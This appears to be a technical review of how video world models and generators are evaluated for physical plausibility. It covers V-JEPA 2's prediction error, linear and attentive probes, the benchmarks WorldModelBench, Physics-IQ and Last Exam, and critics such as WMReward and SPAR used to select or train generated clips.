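In world models that take actions as input, prediction error also responds to both the action and the scene's appearance. Hristov and colleagues tested three such models on a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block. When the frames stayed the same but the model received the reversed action, the error rose in all three, so the models do use the action. In one of them, DINO-WM, a change of hue raised the error by 0.050, compared with 0.003 for a reversed action.

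An object that suddenly changes colour is itself a violation, so a jump in error there isn't necessarily a mistake. A difference in error between colours is harder to justify. In 233 of 256 episodes, LeWorldModel, another of the three, had a higher error when the block turned blue, the agent's colour, than when it turned orange. When the block had its new colour from the start, the error was still higher for blue in 191 episodes. Colour identifies the objects in this task, which might justify treating a blue block differently, but the block moved the same way in either colour.

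### What the features contain

V-JEPA 2 may still encode physical information that its prediction error doesn't reflect. Researchers test this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, like those T V and colleagues trained on a VLM. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of features, so it succeeds only if the information is easy to extract.

Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes to tell possible from impossible clips in IntPhys 2 and tested them on new scenes. The probe using V-JEPA 2's features was right 57.9% of the time. Accuracy was about 50% with features from VideoMAE2, which learned by filling in missing pixels, or with simple statistics about colour and change between frames. V-JEPA 2's advantage is real but small, and its probe was right only 54.8% of the time on clips with unaltered colours. Another probe was right 97.7% of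 the time when identifying which of four colour and brightness treatments a clip had received.

In V-JEPA 2's last layer, a strong hue shift also changes a clip's features about four times as much as a physical violation does. The hue shift moves the features by 8% of the typical distance between unrelated videos, while replacing a possible event with its impossible partner moves them by 2%. The effect of colour is already much smaller than in the first layer tested, where the same hue shift moves the features by 57%.

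More powerful probes recover much more information from the features. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used a probe that can relate features from different places and moments instead of averaging them all first. They scored IntPhys 2 by scene, counting a scene as correct only if the probe rated both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones, which a random ordering achieves one time in six. The probe got 66.0% of the scenes right with V-JEPA 2's features and 73.9% with those of the original VideoMAE, both averaged over three runs. In a single run, it got about 83% and 81% of the individual clips right, respectively. Probes trained on scrambled labels scored around chance, so the method doesn't produce high scores by itself.

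These results fit with the 57.9% from the linear probe. Punzo and colleagues trained their probe on 151 scenes, several times as many as Hristov and colleagues used for each probe, and it could use the order of events. Shuffling the frames lowered V-JEPA 2's score by about 24 points but didn't change V-JEPA 2.1's, so how much the probe used order depended on the model. Some violations don't depend on order. For example, an object that changes colour appears in two colours however the frames are arranged.

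VideoMAE is the clearest example that useful features don't guarantee a useful prediction error. On the first IntPhys benchmark, the prediction error of its successor, VideoMAEv2, did barely better than that of an untrained network. Yet a probe on VideoMAE's features gave the best result on IntPhys 2, where V-JEPA 2's prediction error does no better than guessing.

The probe also outperformed prediction error on a second dataset. Punzo and colleagues adapted Minimal Video Pairs, which pairs similar-looking videos with opposite answers, and nearly all the pairs they kept came from InfLevel and GRASP. Using the first V-JEPA's features, their probe classified both videos correctly in 95.0% of the pairs. Earlier tests using the model's own prediction error had identified the impossible clip only 62% of the time on InfLevel and 66% on GRASP. But the probe was trained on about 3,000 labelled pairs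 from the same kinds of scene, so it may have learned what violations look like in those particular set-ups.

A probe can also succeed on information that the model never uses. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to show that VideoMAE uses the information a probe finds. A linear probe on the sixth layer's features identified impossible clips with 70.1% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the features raised its estimate that a clip was impossible to 100%, and subtracting the direction lowered the estimate to zero.

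But this result is almost automatic, because moving features along a classifier's direction changes the classifier's output. Adding the direction after the sixth layer had no effect, which is also inevitable when the probe reads the sixth layer. The clips came from the original IntPhys and contained its splice, and accuracy was already 69.8% at the earliest layer tested, so the probe may have learned to detect something much simpler than permanence or solidity.

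Developers could use a probe on V-JEPA 2's features as the critic instead of the prediction error. But the probe would need labelled examples of impossible events, and like other trained critics, it could learn any other difference between the possible and impossible clips. Punzo and colleagues tested their probes on new scenes from the same benchmarks, so their scores don't measure how well such a critic would recognise violations in generated video.

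## What benchmarks show when motion is measured instead of judged

A generator's physics score depends heavily on whether it comes from a judge, a comparison with a real recording or a measurement. Alibaba's Wan generators get almost full marks from a learned judge, but only about a third of the marks when their videos are compared with real recordings or measured.

### A judge trained on human labels

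Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldModelBench*, used 350 prompts from seven areas, including driving, robotics and animation. A clip can earn three points for following its instruction, two for picture quality and smoothness, and five for physics. It gets one physics point for each of these conditions it meets:

- Nothing moves without a force.
- Solid objects don't deform or change size irregularly.
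- Liquids flow naturally.
- Objects don't pass through each other.
- Nothing floats or otherwise defies gravity.

Sixty-five people completed this form 8,336 times for clips from 14 generators, producing about 67,000 labels. The researchers then fine-tuned a small VLM on these labels to act as the judge. On held-out clips, its error rate for physics was 24% when it answered directly and 30% when it reasoned first, compared with 36% and 46% for GPT-4o. But people marked only about 17% of the physics points as violations. If the error rate counts each point separately, a judge that never reported a violation would have done better than the trained one.

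In June 2026, Qwen (2026), Alibaba's model team, published WorldModelBench results for its own robot world model and ten other models, presumably scored by this judge. The leading video generators scored at or near the maximum of 5 on physics: 4.80 for Google's Veo 3, 4.83 for Wan 2.6, 4.84 for OpenAI's Sora 2, and 5.00 for Kling 2.6.

All eleven models score at least 0.98 on forces, liquids and gravity, so three of the five physics points no longer separate them. These models include GigaWorld and Vidar, two robot world models that deform objects in about half of their clips. When people rated two 2024 generators with about as much deformation, they found motion without a force in 9% of the clips and gravity errors in about 5%. GigaWorld and Vidar may make fewer of these errors, but it seems more likely that the judge rarely reports them.

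Kling has a perfect score but also the lowest score in the table for following instructions, 1.59 out of 3. The benchmark gives zero for instructions when the subject is missing or stays still. The table doesn't report how much Kling's clips moved, but a generator could get this combination of scores by making clips with very little motion.

### A recording of the same experiment

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 experiments for the Physics-IQ benchmark. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. They filmed each experiment twice, from three fixed angles. A generator receives the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a description, and must produce the next five seconds.

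A program marks the pixels that change from frame to frame, which gives a motion mask for the real clip and another for the generated one. The main measure is their overlap,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}.$$

Suppose a real ball sweeps across 1,000 pixels and the generated ball across 800, with 600 pixels in common. Together they cover 1,200 pixels, so the overlap is 0.5. Physics-IQ calculates this overlap once for the whole clip, once frame by frame, and once with more weight on areas with more motion. A fourth measure compares the pixel values directly. Two real takes don't match exactly (their frame-by-frame overlap averages 0.535), so the benchmark scales its scores so that the match between real takes is worth 100.

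The best of the eight original generators, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 29.5. Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its clips were the hardest for Gemini 1.5 Pro to tell from real ones. Its score was low partly because it often cut to a different view, which ruins the overlap.

*Physics-IQ Verified*, from June 2026, found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 prompts were unclear and that 59 of its recordings contained motion unrelated to the physical effect. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but didn't give the ball's speed. In the recording the ball hits the duck. In a generated video it stopped before reaching the duck, as a slow ball could well have done.

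The repaired benchmark has clearer prompts, excludes the unrelated motion and scores each experiment separately. Six generators scored between 25.3 and 34.8 on it, and their ranking changed, with Wan 2.2 falling from first to third. Its score dropped the most when the unrelated motion was removed, so part of its earlier lead probably came from matching that motion.

### A physical law and a tracked quantity

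World Models' Last Exam in Physics (Gao et al., October 2026) doesn't need a recording. It has 40 experiments in mechanics, optics, liquids, melting, electromagnetism and surface tension, and eight generators made four clips of each.

A VLM first gives each clip a consistency score $C$ from 0 to 100, based on whether the objects persist and the required event is visible. Separately, tracking and segmentation programs take the measurements that determine the physics score $P$, also out of 100. The total is

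$$S = \begin{cases} 0.15\,C + 0.85\,P & \text{if } C \ge 80,\\ 0.15\,C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the free-fall experiment, a ball released from rest should cover distances in the ratio 1:3:5 over three equal periods. If it falls 10 pixels in the first period, it should fall 30 and 50 in the next two. Suppose it falls 25 and 40 instead. Those distances are 17% and 20% too short, which gives a combined error $e$ of 0.18. The formula $1/(1+e/0.10)$ turns this into a score of 0.35. A second score measures whether the ball's acceleration is steady. If that were also 0.35 and the consistency score were 95, the total would be 44.

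Every free-fall clip passed the consistency screen, but the average total score was only 26.6. Consistency contributes 12 to 15 points to any clip that passes, so the physics score must have averaged about 14 to 17 out of 100. The balls visibly fell and did not disappear, but they fell at the wrong rates.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the highest overall score, 57.76. The formulas seem sound, since 480 animations calculated from the physical laws averaged 97.5 for physics, although clean animations are easier to track than generated footage. For pairs of clips, the measured scores matched a human rater's ordering 51.6% of the time, compared with 43.4% when the same VLM scored physics directly. Two human raters agreed with each other 56.6% of the time.

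However, some experiments are scored much more leniently than others. A 10% error halves the main score in several of the pendulum experiments, but a reflected ray of light can be 10 degrees off and still score 0.9. In an experiment with two connected tubes of water, a video can still score about 0.9 when the water levels differ by a tenth of the picture's height. All eight generators scored at least 93 on that experiment, perhaps partly because of this loose tolerance.

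### Why the scores differ so much

The table shows the physics score from WorldModelBench and the overall scores from the other two benchmarks, with each generator's version in brackets.

| Generator family | WorldModelBench (out of 5) | Physics-IQ Verified (out of 100) | Last Exam (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 4.84 (Sora 2) | 26.5 (Sora 2) | – |
| Wan | 4.83 (2.6) | 32.2 (2.2) | 35.7 (2.2) |
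| Cosmos | 4.86 (2025 release) | 29.1 (3 Nano) | 42.5 (3 Super) |
| Kling | 5.00 (2.6) | – | – |
| HunyuanVideo | – | 33.4 (1.5) | 32.0 (1.5) |
| MiniMax | – | – | 54.9 (H3) |
| Seedance | – | – | 57.8 (2.5) |

Sora 2 is the only model with both a WorldModelBench score and another score under the same name. Its score on the original Physics-IQ, with the original prompts, fell from 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 to an average of 12.7 in April 2026. Better prompts doubled the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. Versions and prompts can therefore change a score by tens of points, but they don't explain the whole gap, because even the October run scored only 40.6 under the repaired scoring.

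A larger part of the explanation is that the benchmarks set different standards for full marks. A clip gets 5 on WorldModelBench if it has no obvious violation of five broad rules. To get 100 on Physics-IQ, it must match the recording as closely as a second real take does, and to get full marks on the Last Exam, it must fit the physical law exactly. Human raters also score generously on WorldModelBench. They gave Kling 1.5, a 2024 generator, 4.59 out of 5 for physics, so a high score there doesn't imply that the judge is faulty.

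Averages also make faults look rarer than they are. Kling 1.5's score of 4.59 means an average of 0.41 violations per clip. Since 12% of its clips had a deformed object, between 12% and 41% must have broken at least one rule. By the same reasoning, Sora 2's score of 4.84 means the judge found a fault in roughly 9% to 16% of its clips. The experts in *Physion-Eval* found faults in most clips, but they also counted flicker and watched events chosen for their physics.

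The judge itself seems somewhat lenient. It gave 13 of the 14 original generators a higher total than people did, by up to 0.55 points out of 10. That is small compared with the gap between benchmarks. But the judge was trained on clips from older generators, and Qwen's table has no human ratings to show whether the judge is more lenient on newer ones.

### What each method misses

A clip in which nothing moves can get full marks for physics on WorldModelBench, as long as no object is frozen in mid-air. On Physics-IQ, the same clip scores zero on all three overlap measures because it has no motion to compare with the real recording.

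Measuring motion doesn't always stop a generator from scoring well by keeping things still. On the Last Exam, it depends on the experiment. In one, a board tilts until two blocks start to slide, and blocks that never slide still get 70 out of 100 for physics. If such a clip passed the consistency screen, its total would be between 71.5 and 74.5, higher than the average for six of the eight generators on that experiment.

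A judge with broad rules also misses quantitative errors. WorldModelBench tests whether a ball floats, but not whether it accelerates at the right rate. Comparing generated video with a recording can instead penalise a clip that obeys physics but shows a different outcome. Comparing two real takes accounts for chance differences between runs of the same experiment, but not for anything the first frame and prompt leave open, such as the weight of a ball or how hard someone pushed it.

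Measurement works only if the software can follow the objects. When it can't extract a required quantity, the Last Exam usually gives the clip a zero, even though the clip may not have broken any physical law. All eight generators got zero for physics on an experiment with melting ice that contains a stone, and it's impossible to tell from the totals alone how many of those zeros came from real violations. The consistency screen also depends on a VLM. It passed 89.4% of clips from the easier experiments but only 56.9% from the hardest ones.

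Tracking failures can also raise a score. *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (Oh and Yun, 2026) measured whether the geometry of generated robot videos stayed consistent between frames. Videos in which the robot never touched the object scored well because nothing was distorted. When Oh and Yun inserted badly corrupted frames into other videos, the measured error sometimes fell to zero, probably because the software could no longer match any points. A generator rewarded for low error could learn to avoid contact or, in the worst case, to produce footage the software can't track.

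### Testing whether causes matter

Researchers can test whether the events in a generated video depend on the right causes by changing one condition and checking whether the outcome changes as it should.

*SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators on 222 pairs of experiments. In one pair, an unpeeled orange floats because its peel holds air, while a peeled orange sinks. The generator gets the set-up and the condition but not the outcome. A VLM then reports what happens in each clip without being given the condition or the correct answer. The VLM is still a learned judge, but it only has to classify the orange as floating or sinking, not assess whether the physics is right.

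Seedance 2.5 did best, showing the correct outcome in 53.8% of single clips but getting both clips right in only 24.8% of pairs. The other nine generators got 1.4% to 15.8% of pairs right. A generator that makes every orange float would get half of the single clips right but none of the pairs. Among pairs with two clear outcomes, the ten generators showed the same outcome under both conditions 56% to 92% of the time.

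Missing knowledge explains only some of these failures. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, which can answer in text as well as generate video, predicted both outcomes correctly in text for 63.1% of the pairs but showed both correctly in video for only 9.0%. Adding the correct outcome to the prompt raised the average share of pairs that six open generators showed correctly from 5.6% to 19.5%, so they often failed to show an outcome even when the prompt stated it.

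Li, Xu and colleagues tested longer cascades in October 2026. They simulated 50 scenes and recorded which events depended on which. They then gave nine open generators the first frame and a description of each scene. On average, the generated motion overlapped with the simulated motion by 0.194 over the whole clip but only 0.043 frame by frame. The generators often moved roughly the right parts of the scene, but at the wrong times.

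Describing the whole chain of events in the prompt raised the frame-by-frame overlap to 0.067. Stretching and compressing the clips to fit the simulation's timing raised it further, to 0.104, so mistimed events explain part of the mismatch. Even a perfect generator might not reach 1, because the first frame and prompt may not determine the exact course of a long cascade.

To test the causal links more directly, the researchers then removed, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, and ran the simulation again. If removing one domino stops the rest of its row from falling, the generated video should show those dominoes still standing and an unconnected ball rolling as before. The test therefore has to measure both the motion that should change and the motion that should stay the same, because a generator can fail by ignoring the missing domino or by producing an entirely new scene.

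All nine generators rarely produced the right changes, and they also did poorly at preserving motion that should have stayed the same, with the highest overlaps only about 0.25 to 0.30. In a closer study of 90 clips, 84.4% of the first failures were more basic than causal errors, such as an object changing identity or an expected event never happening. Because most of these clips went wrong before there was a causal chain to follow, the low scores don't isolate a failure to understand causes.

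### What a higher score means after training

A higher physics score on WorldModelBench means that the judge detected fewer faults in the trained generator's clips. Three of the five points are already near their maximum, so the gain will mostly come from less deformation and fewer objects passing through each other. The score could also rise because the clips contain less movement, so the instruction-following score and the amount of motion need checking too. If the same judge supplied the training reward, a higher score isn't independent evidence of better physics.

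A higher Physics-IQ score means that the generated motion is closer to the recordings, which could reflect better physics or just a steadier camera. A fair comparison uses the same prompts before and after training. If the generator runs on a company's servers, the original version should also be retested at about the same time as the trained one, given how much Sora 2's score changed.

On the Last Exam, a higher physics score on a strictly marked experiment is good evidence that the measured quantity follows the physical law more closely. The total score is less informative because it also depends on whether the clip passes a consistency screen. For a clip with a physics score of 50, raising the consistency score from 79 to 80 lifts the total from about 12 to 54.5, even if the motion is unchanged.

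None of these gains shows that the generator has learned how outcomes depend on their causes. A rise in the share of SciWorldBench pairs with both outcomes correct would be better evidence, especially on experiments unlike those used in training. Higher single-clip accuracy isn't enough, because the generator could achieve it by showing the more familiar outcome more clearly.

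## Choosing among generated videos with a critic

Best-of-N selection is the clearest test of a critic as a reward because it leaves the generator unchanged. A random choice among the N clips scores the same, on average, as a single clip from the generator. If the critic's choices score higher on an independent measure, the gain must come from its ranking. If the generator were instead trained with the critic as a reward, a higher score could also come from extra data or a change in the clips' style.

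### Filtering with a yes-or-no judge

A simple way to select clips is to discard every one that a VLM judge calls unrealistic. If a fraction $f$ of the clips are faulty, and the judge passes a share $p_f$ of the faulty clips and $p_s$ of the sound ones, the faulty share among the clips it passes is

$$\frac{f\,p_f}{f\,p_f + (1-f)\,p_s}.$$

Suppose 80 of 100 clips are faulty. In *Physion-Eval*, Gemini 3.0 Pro passed about 74.4% of the faulty third-person clips. The best J of any judge was 19.1%, and if that was Gemini's, it passed 93.5% of the sound clips. At those rates it would pass about 60 faulty clips and 19 sound ones, so 76% of the clips it passed would be faulty. With the first-person figures (90.1% and a J of 9.8%), the share would be 78%. To reduce the share to 50%, a judge would have to pass sound clips at four times the rate of faulty ones.

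These estimates may be too favourable, because the physically plausible clips in that test were real recordings. A judge might pass fewer plausible clips if they were generated too.

A yes-or-no judge also leaves many ties. At these rates, it would pass 12 or 13 of 16 candidates and give no way to rank them. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) used three VLMs to score each candidate 1 or 0, and the physics scores of the selected videos did not consistently improve as the number of candidates grew.

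### WMReward

Yuan and colleagues call their critic WMReward. It slides a window of 16 frames along the clip, eight frames at a time. V-JEPA 2 receives the first eight frames of each window and predicts the features of the other eight. It then encodes the whole window to get the actual features. The reward is the average agreement between the two,

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(\hat z_k, z_k),$$

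where $K$ is the number of windows, $\hat z_k$ the predicted features and $z_k$ the actual ones. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. (The formula in the paper is one minus the cosine, which is a surprise score, but the method selects for agreement.)

The critic can also steer a clip while the generator is still removing noise from it, a technique called guidance. At regular intervals, the method estimates what the finished clip will look like, calculates which change would raise the reward, and moves the noisy clip slightly in that direction.

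The main test was Motamed and colleagues' Physics-IQ, which scores a generated continuation by how closely it matches a real recording. Each critic chose among 16 candidates. For the VLMs, the researchers scored each candidate by how strongly the model favored the answer "1", which avoids ties.

| Generator | Alone | Qwen2.5-VL chooses | Qwen3-VL chooses | WMReward chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
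| vLDM, from one image | 27.76 | 26.21 | 28.51 | 32.90 |
| MAGI-1, from one image | 29.77 | 24.99 | 30.21 | 36.56 |
| Wan 2.2, from one image | 38.26 | 37.58 | 38.51 | 44.39 |
| Sora 2, from one image | 42.30 | 38.69 | 42.54 | 46.43 |
| MAGI-1, from three seconds of video | 55.22 | 54.71 | 54.42 | 60.34 |

Selecting clips with WMReward raised every generator's score by four to seven points, while selecting with Qwen3-VL made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-VL did worse than no selection, so for some prompts it must have picked clips that matched the recording less well. Both VLMs are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a newer judge might do much better.

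Guidance alone changed the scores by at most 0.2 points. Adding it to best-of-16 selection raised the score in the last row of the table to 62.00 but slightly lowered MAGI-1's score from a single image, to 36.28. For MAGI-1, using both takes about 80 times as long as generating a single clip, while selection alone takes 16 times as long.

People also preferred the clips that WMReward helped to produce, though by less than the benchmark scores might suggest. Five annotators compared these clips with ordinary MAGI-1 clips on all 198 Physics-IQ scenarios. For physical plausibility, the WMReward clips won 54.9% or 58.7% of the comparisons, depending on how neutral answers are counted. The paper seems to have swapped the labels on these figures, because counting each neutral answer as half a win should give the figure closer to 50%. The 11.4% improvement the paper highlights comes from a separate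 comparison of 100 clips made from text prompts, and is the gap between 55.7% and 44.3% in overall preference.

WMReward doesn't take the text prompt as input, so a clip can also score well if it leaves out the difficult event. On VideoPhy, choosing among eight MAGI-1 clips raised the share that passed an automatic physics check from 25.0% to 32.8%, but lowered the share that matched the prompt from 54.4% to 45.3%. When guidance was used as well, people rated the selected and unselected MAGI-1 clips almost equally on following the prompt.

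### Correcting for easy scenery

WMReward can score a clip higher because its scenery is easy to predict. Even clips made from the same prompt differ in background, lighting and camera angle, and a plain wall is easier to predict than a crumpled cloth. *SPAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a weight descends on a foam cup, and WMReward scores a less plausible clip above one in which the cup visibly compresses.

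SPAR corrects for this by measuring how hard each clip's scenery is to predict. It takes the first and middle frames, repeats each one to make a motionless clip, and measures V-JEPA 2's prediction error on both. The basic reward is

$$B = E_{\text{still}} - E_{\text{video}},$$

where $E_{\text{still}}$ is the average error on the motionless clips and $E_{\text{video}}$ is the error on the actual one. Suppose clip A has an error of 0.20 and its motionless versions 0.15, while clip B has 0.26 and 0.24. WMReward chooses A because its error is lower. SPAR chooses B, because −0.02 is higher than −0.05.

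If the scenery adds the same amount to both errors, the subtraction removes that amount. But stillness itself may raise the error, as Hristov and colleagues' test with frozen frames suggests.

The full version of SPAR gives extra weight to the parts of the picture with the highest error, since contact and deformation usually affect only a small area. Over time, it gives the highest errors less weight. Of the five windows in a clip, the two with the highest average error get a weight of 0.02 each, and the other three get 0.32 each. The reasoning is that a sudden but possible event, such as an impact, is also hard to predict. Leaving out this time weighting lowered the scores on all three benchmarks, even though a vanishing object would probably raise the error in the same windows that it discounts. A final term compares predictions made from eight earlier frames with predictions made from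 four.

Zhang and colleagues tested SPAR on three candidates per prompt from MiniMax-H3, a much newer generator than MAGI-1. They used Physics-IQ Verified and two benchmarks with text prompts, PhyGenBench and VideoPhy-2 Hard. PhyGenBench has 160 prompts about physical phenomena, and automatic evaluators score whether the phenomenon appears and unfolds correctly. VideoPhy-2 Hard has 180 prompts, and its score is the percentage of clips that GPT-6 Sol rates at least 4 out of 5 on both physics and following the prompt.

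| Choice among three clips | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | VideoPhy-2 Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.59 | 62.08 | 59.81 |
| WMReward | 42.88 | 61.88 | 61.11 |
| SPAR | 44.47 | 65.00 | 62.78 |

WMReward did no better than random choice on PhyGenBench. It also did no better on clips from a small Wan model, scoring 61.25 compared with 62.78 for random choice. SPAR scored 64.38 on those clips with its settings unchanged, so its advantage isn't limited to one generator.

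SPAR's lead is small, though. On VideoPhy-2 Hard, 113 of its chosen clips succeeded, compared with 110 of WMReward's. With GPT-6 Sol doing most of the scoring on PhyGenBench instead, SPAR's gain over random choice shrank from 2.9 points to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues also tried 8,100 combinations of SPAR's settings on these benchmarks, so some of its lead may come from tuning. In a blind study of 15 scenes, people rated the physical plausibility of SPAR's choices at 4.08 out of 5, WMReward's at 4.00, and random choices at 3.66. The study supports using a critic to choose videos, but it is too small to show which of the two is better.

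In another test, Zhang and colleagues selected clips using only the part of the reward that comes from the motionless versions, which contains no information about movement. This scored 62.78 on VideoPhy-2 Hard, the same as full SPAR, and 40.75 on Physics-IQ Verified, about the same as random choice. SPAR's gain on Physics-IQ Verified therefore depends on the actual video, but its gain on VideoPhy-2 Hard could come entirely from choosing clips whose still frames are hard to predict.

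### Why a poor detector can still choose well

On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2's prediction error distinguishes possible from impossible videos at close to chance. In the platform experiment, the error was lower for a ball that fell through a solid surface than for one that did not. Yet choosing clips by the same kind of error clearly improves scores on Physics-IQ.

This is partly because ranking clips from one prompt is easier than detecting violations across all prompts. Suppose a possible clip of a candle has an error of 0.10 and an impossible one 0.14, while the errors for a cluttered kitchen are 0.30 and 0.34. A threshold of 0.20 flags both kitchen clips and neither candle clip, so it is right about two of the four clips. Choosing the clip with the lower error in each scene is right both times, because the scene's difficulty affects both clips equally.

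Selection also doesn't need an accurate ranking. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the possible gain a critic achieves. They generated 16 continuations of each Physics-IQ video with MAGI-1 and compared several critics with an oracle, which always picks the clip with the highest benchmark score. In their runs, MAGI-1 scored 50.01 alone, 62.29 with WMReward and 72.9 with the oracle, so WMReward achieved 54% of the possible gain.

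If critic scores and benchmark scores follow a joint normal distribution for each prompt, that percentage equals the correlation $\rho$ between them. The chance of ordering two random candidates correctly is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

which is 68% for a correlation of 0.54. A critic can thus order almost a third of pairs wrongly and still produce a gain of 12 points, because choosing from 16 clips makes the most of a weak signal.

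But neither point fully explains the result, because IntPhys 2 and the platform experiment also compare clips of closely matched scenes, and V-JEPA 2 still does badly. The critic probably also has different flaws to detect. The impossible clips in those tests are clean simulations with a single violation, while generated candidates also differ in flicker, unwanted camera movement and objects that lose their shape. These flaws can make a clip harder to predict and a worse match for a recording from a fixed camera. A critic could therefore raise the Physics-IQ score without recognising a violation of solidity or permanence.

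Results from GeoPhys, Internò and colleagues' own critic, support this explanation. GeoPhys uses networks trained only on still images, tracks how their features change from frame to frame, and penalises jerky changes. The researchers say it gives a clip the same score forwards and backwards, so it can't detect an effect that comes before its cause. Yet it raised MAGI-1's score to 64.50, more than WMReward did. Across the critics in this test, higher Physics-IQ scores also went with less movement. The researchers interpret this as spurious motion being removed, but a critic can also remove necessary motion. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a statue should turn on a rotating base, but both WMReward and GeoPhys selected a clip in which it hardly moves.

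Internò and colleagues also report that GeoPhys identifies the impossible clip in 93.3% of IntPhys 2 pairs, which would make it a far better detector than V-JEPA 2. That score comes from combining four networks that are each right only 59% to 62% of the time, and four independent signals of that strength would normally reach about 70% together. The reported score is closer to the share of pairs that at least one network gets right, so the individual results are a safer guide. The image-to-video results should also be treated with caution, because the table repeats identical sub-scores for different generators.

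### Choosing before the clips are finished

Best-of-16 selection uses most of its computing time on clips that the user never sees. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) tried to reject candidates earlier, while the clips were still noisy, using the generator's internal features.

The researchers first trained linear probes on features from the generator CogVideoX-2B, using clips that people had rated for physics. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random plausible clip scores higher than a random implausible one. The best probe had an AUC of 0.638 and worked as well at the highest noise level tested as at lower ones. However, the features mostly reflected which generator had made the clip. Probes trained on one generator's clips and tested on another's had an average AUC of only 0.538, so the researchers trained a separate critic for each generator.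 These critics were small networks with AUCs between 0.657 and 0.684.

The method starts four clips from different random noise. It discards the two lowest-scoring clips partway through and another a little later, then finishes only the one that remains. On CogVideoX-2B, this took 490 seconds, while finishing all four clips and then choosing one took 778. Both approaches scored 0.515 on PhyGenBench.

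Random choice on the same schedule scored 0.490, so the critic added 0.025. The paper also lists 0.370 for the generator alone and attributes much of the improvement to starting several clips, but choosing at random from four clips can't raise the average score. The 0.370 is an earlier published result from a single run, so the gap between 0.370 and 0.490 more likely comes from variation between runs or differences in setup.

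Results on larger generators were mixed. On CogVideoX-5B, selection raised the score only from 0.363 to 0.365, but adding guidance from the same critic raised it to 0.496. On Wan 2.1-14B, selection raised the score from 0.569 to 0.612, but the kept and discarded clips had almost the same critic scores, so some of that gain may be chance. Guidance didn't help on Wan 2.1-14B, and GPT-4o rated the guided and original clips as tied on 157 of 160 prompts.

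*Proprio* (2026) ranks clips by the generator's own denoising error instead of using a trained critic. Tang and colleagues tested a similar score, LikePhys, as a baseline. Its AUC was 0.554 and 0.488 on the two CogVideoX models and 0.627 on Wan, so how well this kind of score works seems to depend on the generator.

### How far selection can push a generator

Selection always returns a clip, even if every candidate is faulty. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a brittle glass hits a metal surface, and none of the candidates shows it shattering properly. Users can't detect such cases from a score that only ranks clips. They would need a score with a threshold for faults that means the same thing for every prompt.

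Selection also limits how much a flaw in the critic can affect the output. With N candidates, no clip can become more than N times as likely as before. If one clip in 10,000 gets a high score because of a flaw in the critic, such clips will make up at most one in 625 of the choices from 16 candidates. WMReward's scores kept rising up to 16 candidates, but training has no such limit, so this result is little evidence of how reliable WMReward would be as a training reward.

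Choosing videos with a critic does not change the generator. Without the critic, its next clip is as likely to be faulty as before, so better results from selection are not evidence that the generator has learned any physics.

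## Video generators trained against learned critics

Training on a critic's scores changes the generator itself, so good clips that were too rare for selection to find can become common, as can errors that the critic scores highly. Papers on this kind of training usually report that some physics score went up. To judge whether the physics improved as well, readers can check whether people or a critic unrelated to the reward tested the trained generator, whether its clips contain less motion than before, and whether a score based on measurement or on a real recording went up.

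The question about motion matters because lost motion, as in the CoRe and GraftOOD experiments, is the best-documented side effect. Even an accurate critic can cause it. Suppose a generator gets 4 in 10 kicks right, but 9 in 10 scenes of a player standing next to the ball. An accurate physics critic gives the standing player a higher average score, so training favours standing unless another part of the reward requires the kick.

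### Letting the critic choose the pairs

In *PhysCorr*, Wang, Wang and Li (2025) built a reward model with two parts. One part measures how similar consecutive frames are, using features from the image network DINOv2. For the other part, a language model writes an easy question and a harder one about the mechanics of the scene, and a small VLM answers them from the video. A clip gets 0 if the first answer is wrong, 0.5 if only the second is wrong, and 1 if both are right. The researchers used human ratings of 10 clips for each of 300 prompts to set the balance between the parts.

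They then generated four clips for each of 108 prompts, took the highest- and lowest-scoring clips as winner and loser, and trained two generators with DPO. The dynamic degree barely changed, going from 42.5 to 41.7 for VideoCrafter2 and from 94.4 to 94.8 for Wan 2.1. A loss of motion would have been unsurprising, because a frozen clip gets the highest possible frame similarity. With only 108 pairs, the training may have been too slight to change much.

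The physics gains were small too. On VBench2, which has separate scores for physics, the mechanics score rose from 65.6 to 67.1 for VideoCrafter2 and from 60.9 to 62.6 for Wan 2.1. The largest gain, which the paper gives as 30%, was in VideoCrafter2's "motion rationality" score, which rose from 17.2 to 22.4 out of 100. Wang and colleagues neither asked people to compare the clips nor tested the clips against real recordings. They also give no confidence intervals, so noise could account for much of the gain.

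### Making a real video the winner

In *PhyGDPO*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) always used a real video as the winner in each pair, which avoided the risk of a critic choosing the wrong one. They filtered a million captioned videos down to 135,000 with clear physical events, then chose about 17,000, favoring actions that scored poorly with VideoCon-Physics. The losers were clips that the generator, Wan 2.1-14B, made from the same captions.

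VideoCon-Physics also sets how much each pair counts. It scores the generated clip for physics and for agreement with the caption, and 1 minus the average of the two scores is the difficulty $v$. Up to a constant, the loss for a pair is

$$-\gamma(v)\,\log\sigma\big(\alpha(v)\,\beta\,[\Delta_{\text{real}}-\Delta_{\text{gen}}]\big),$$

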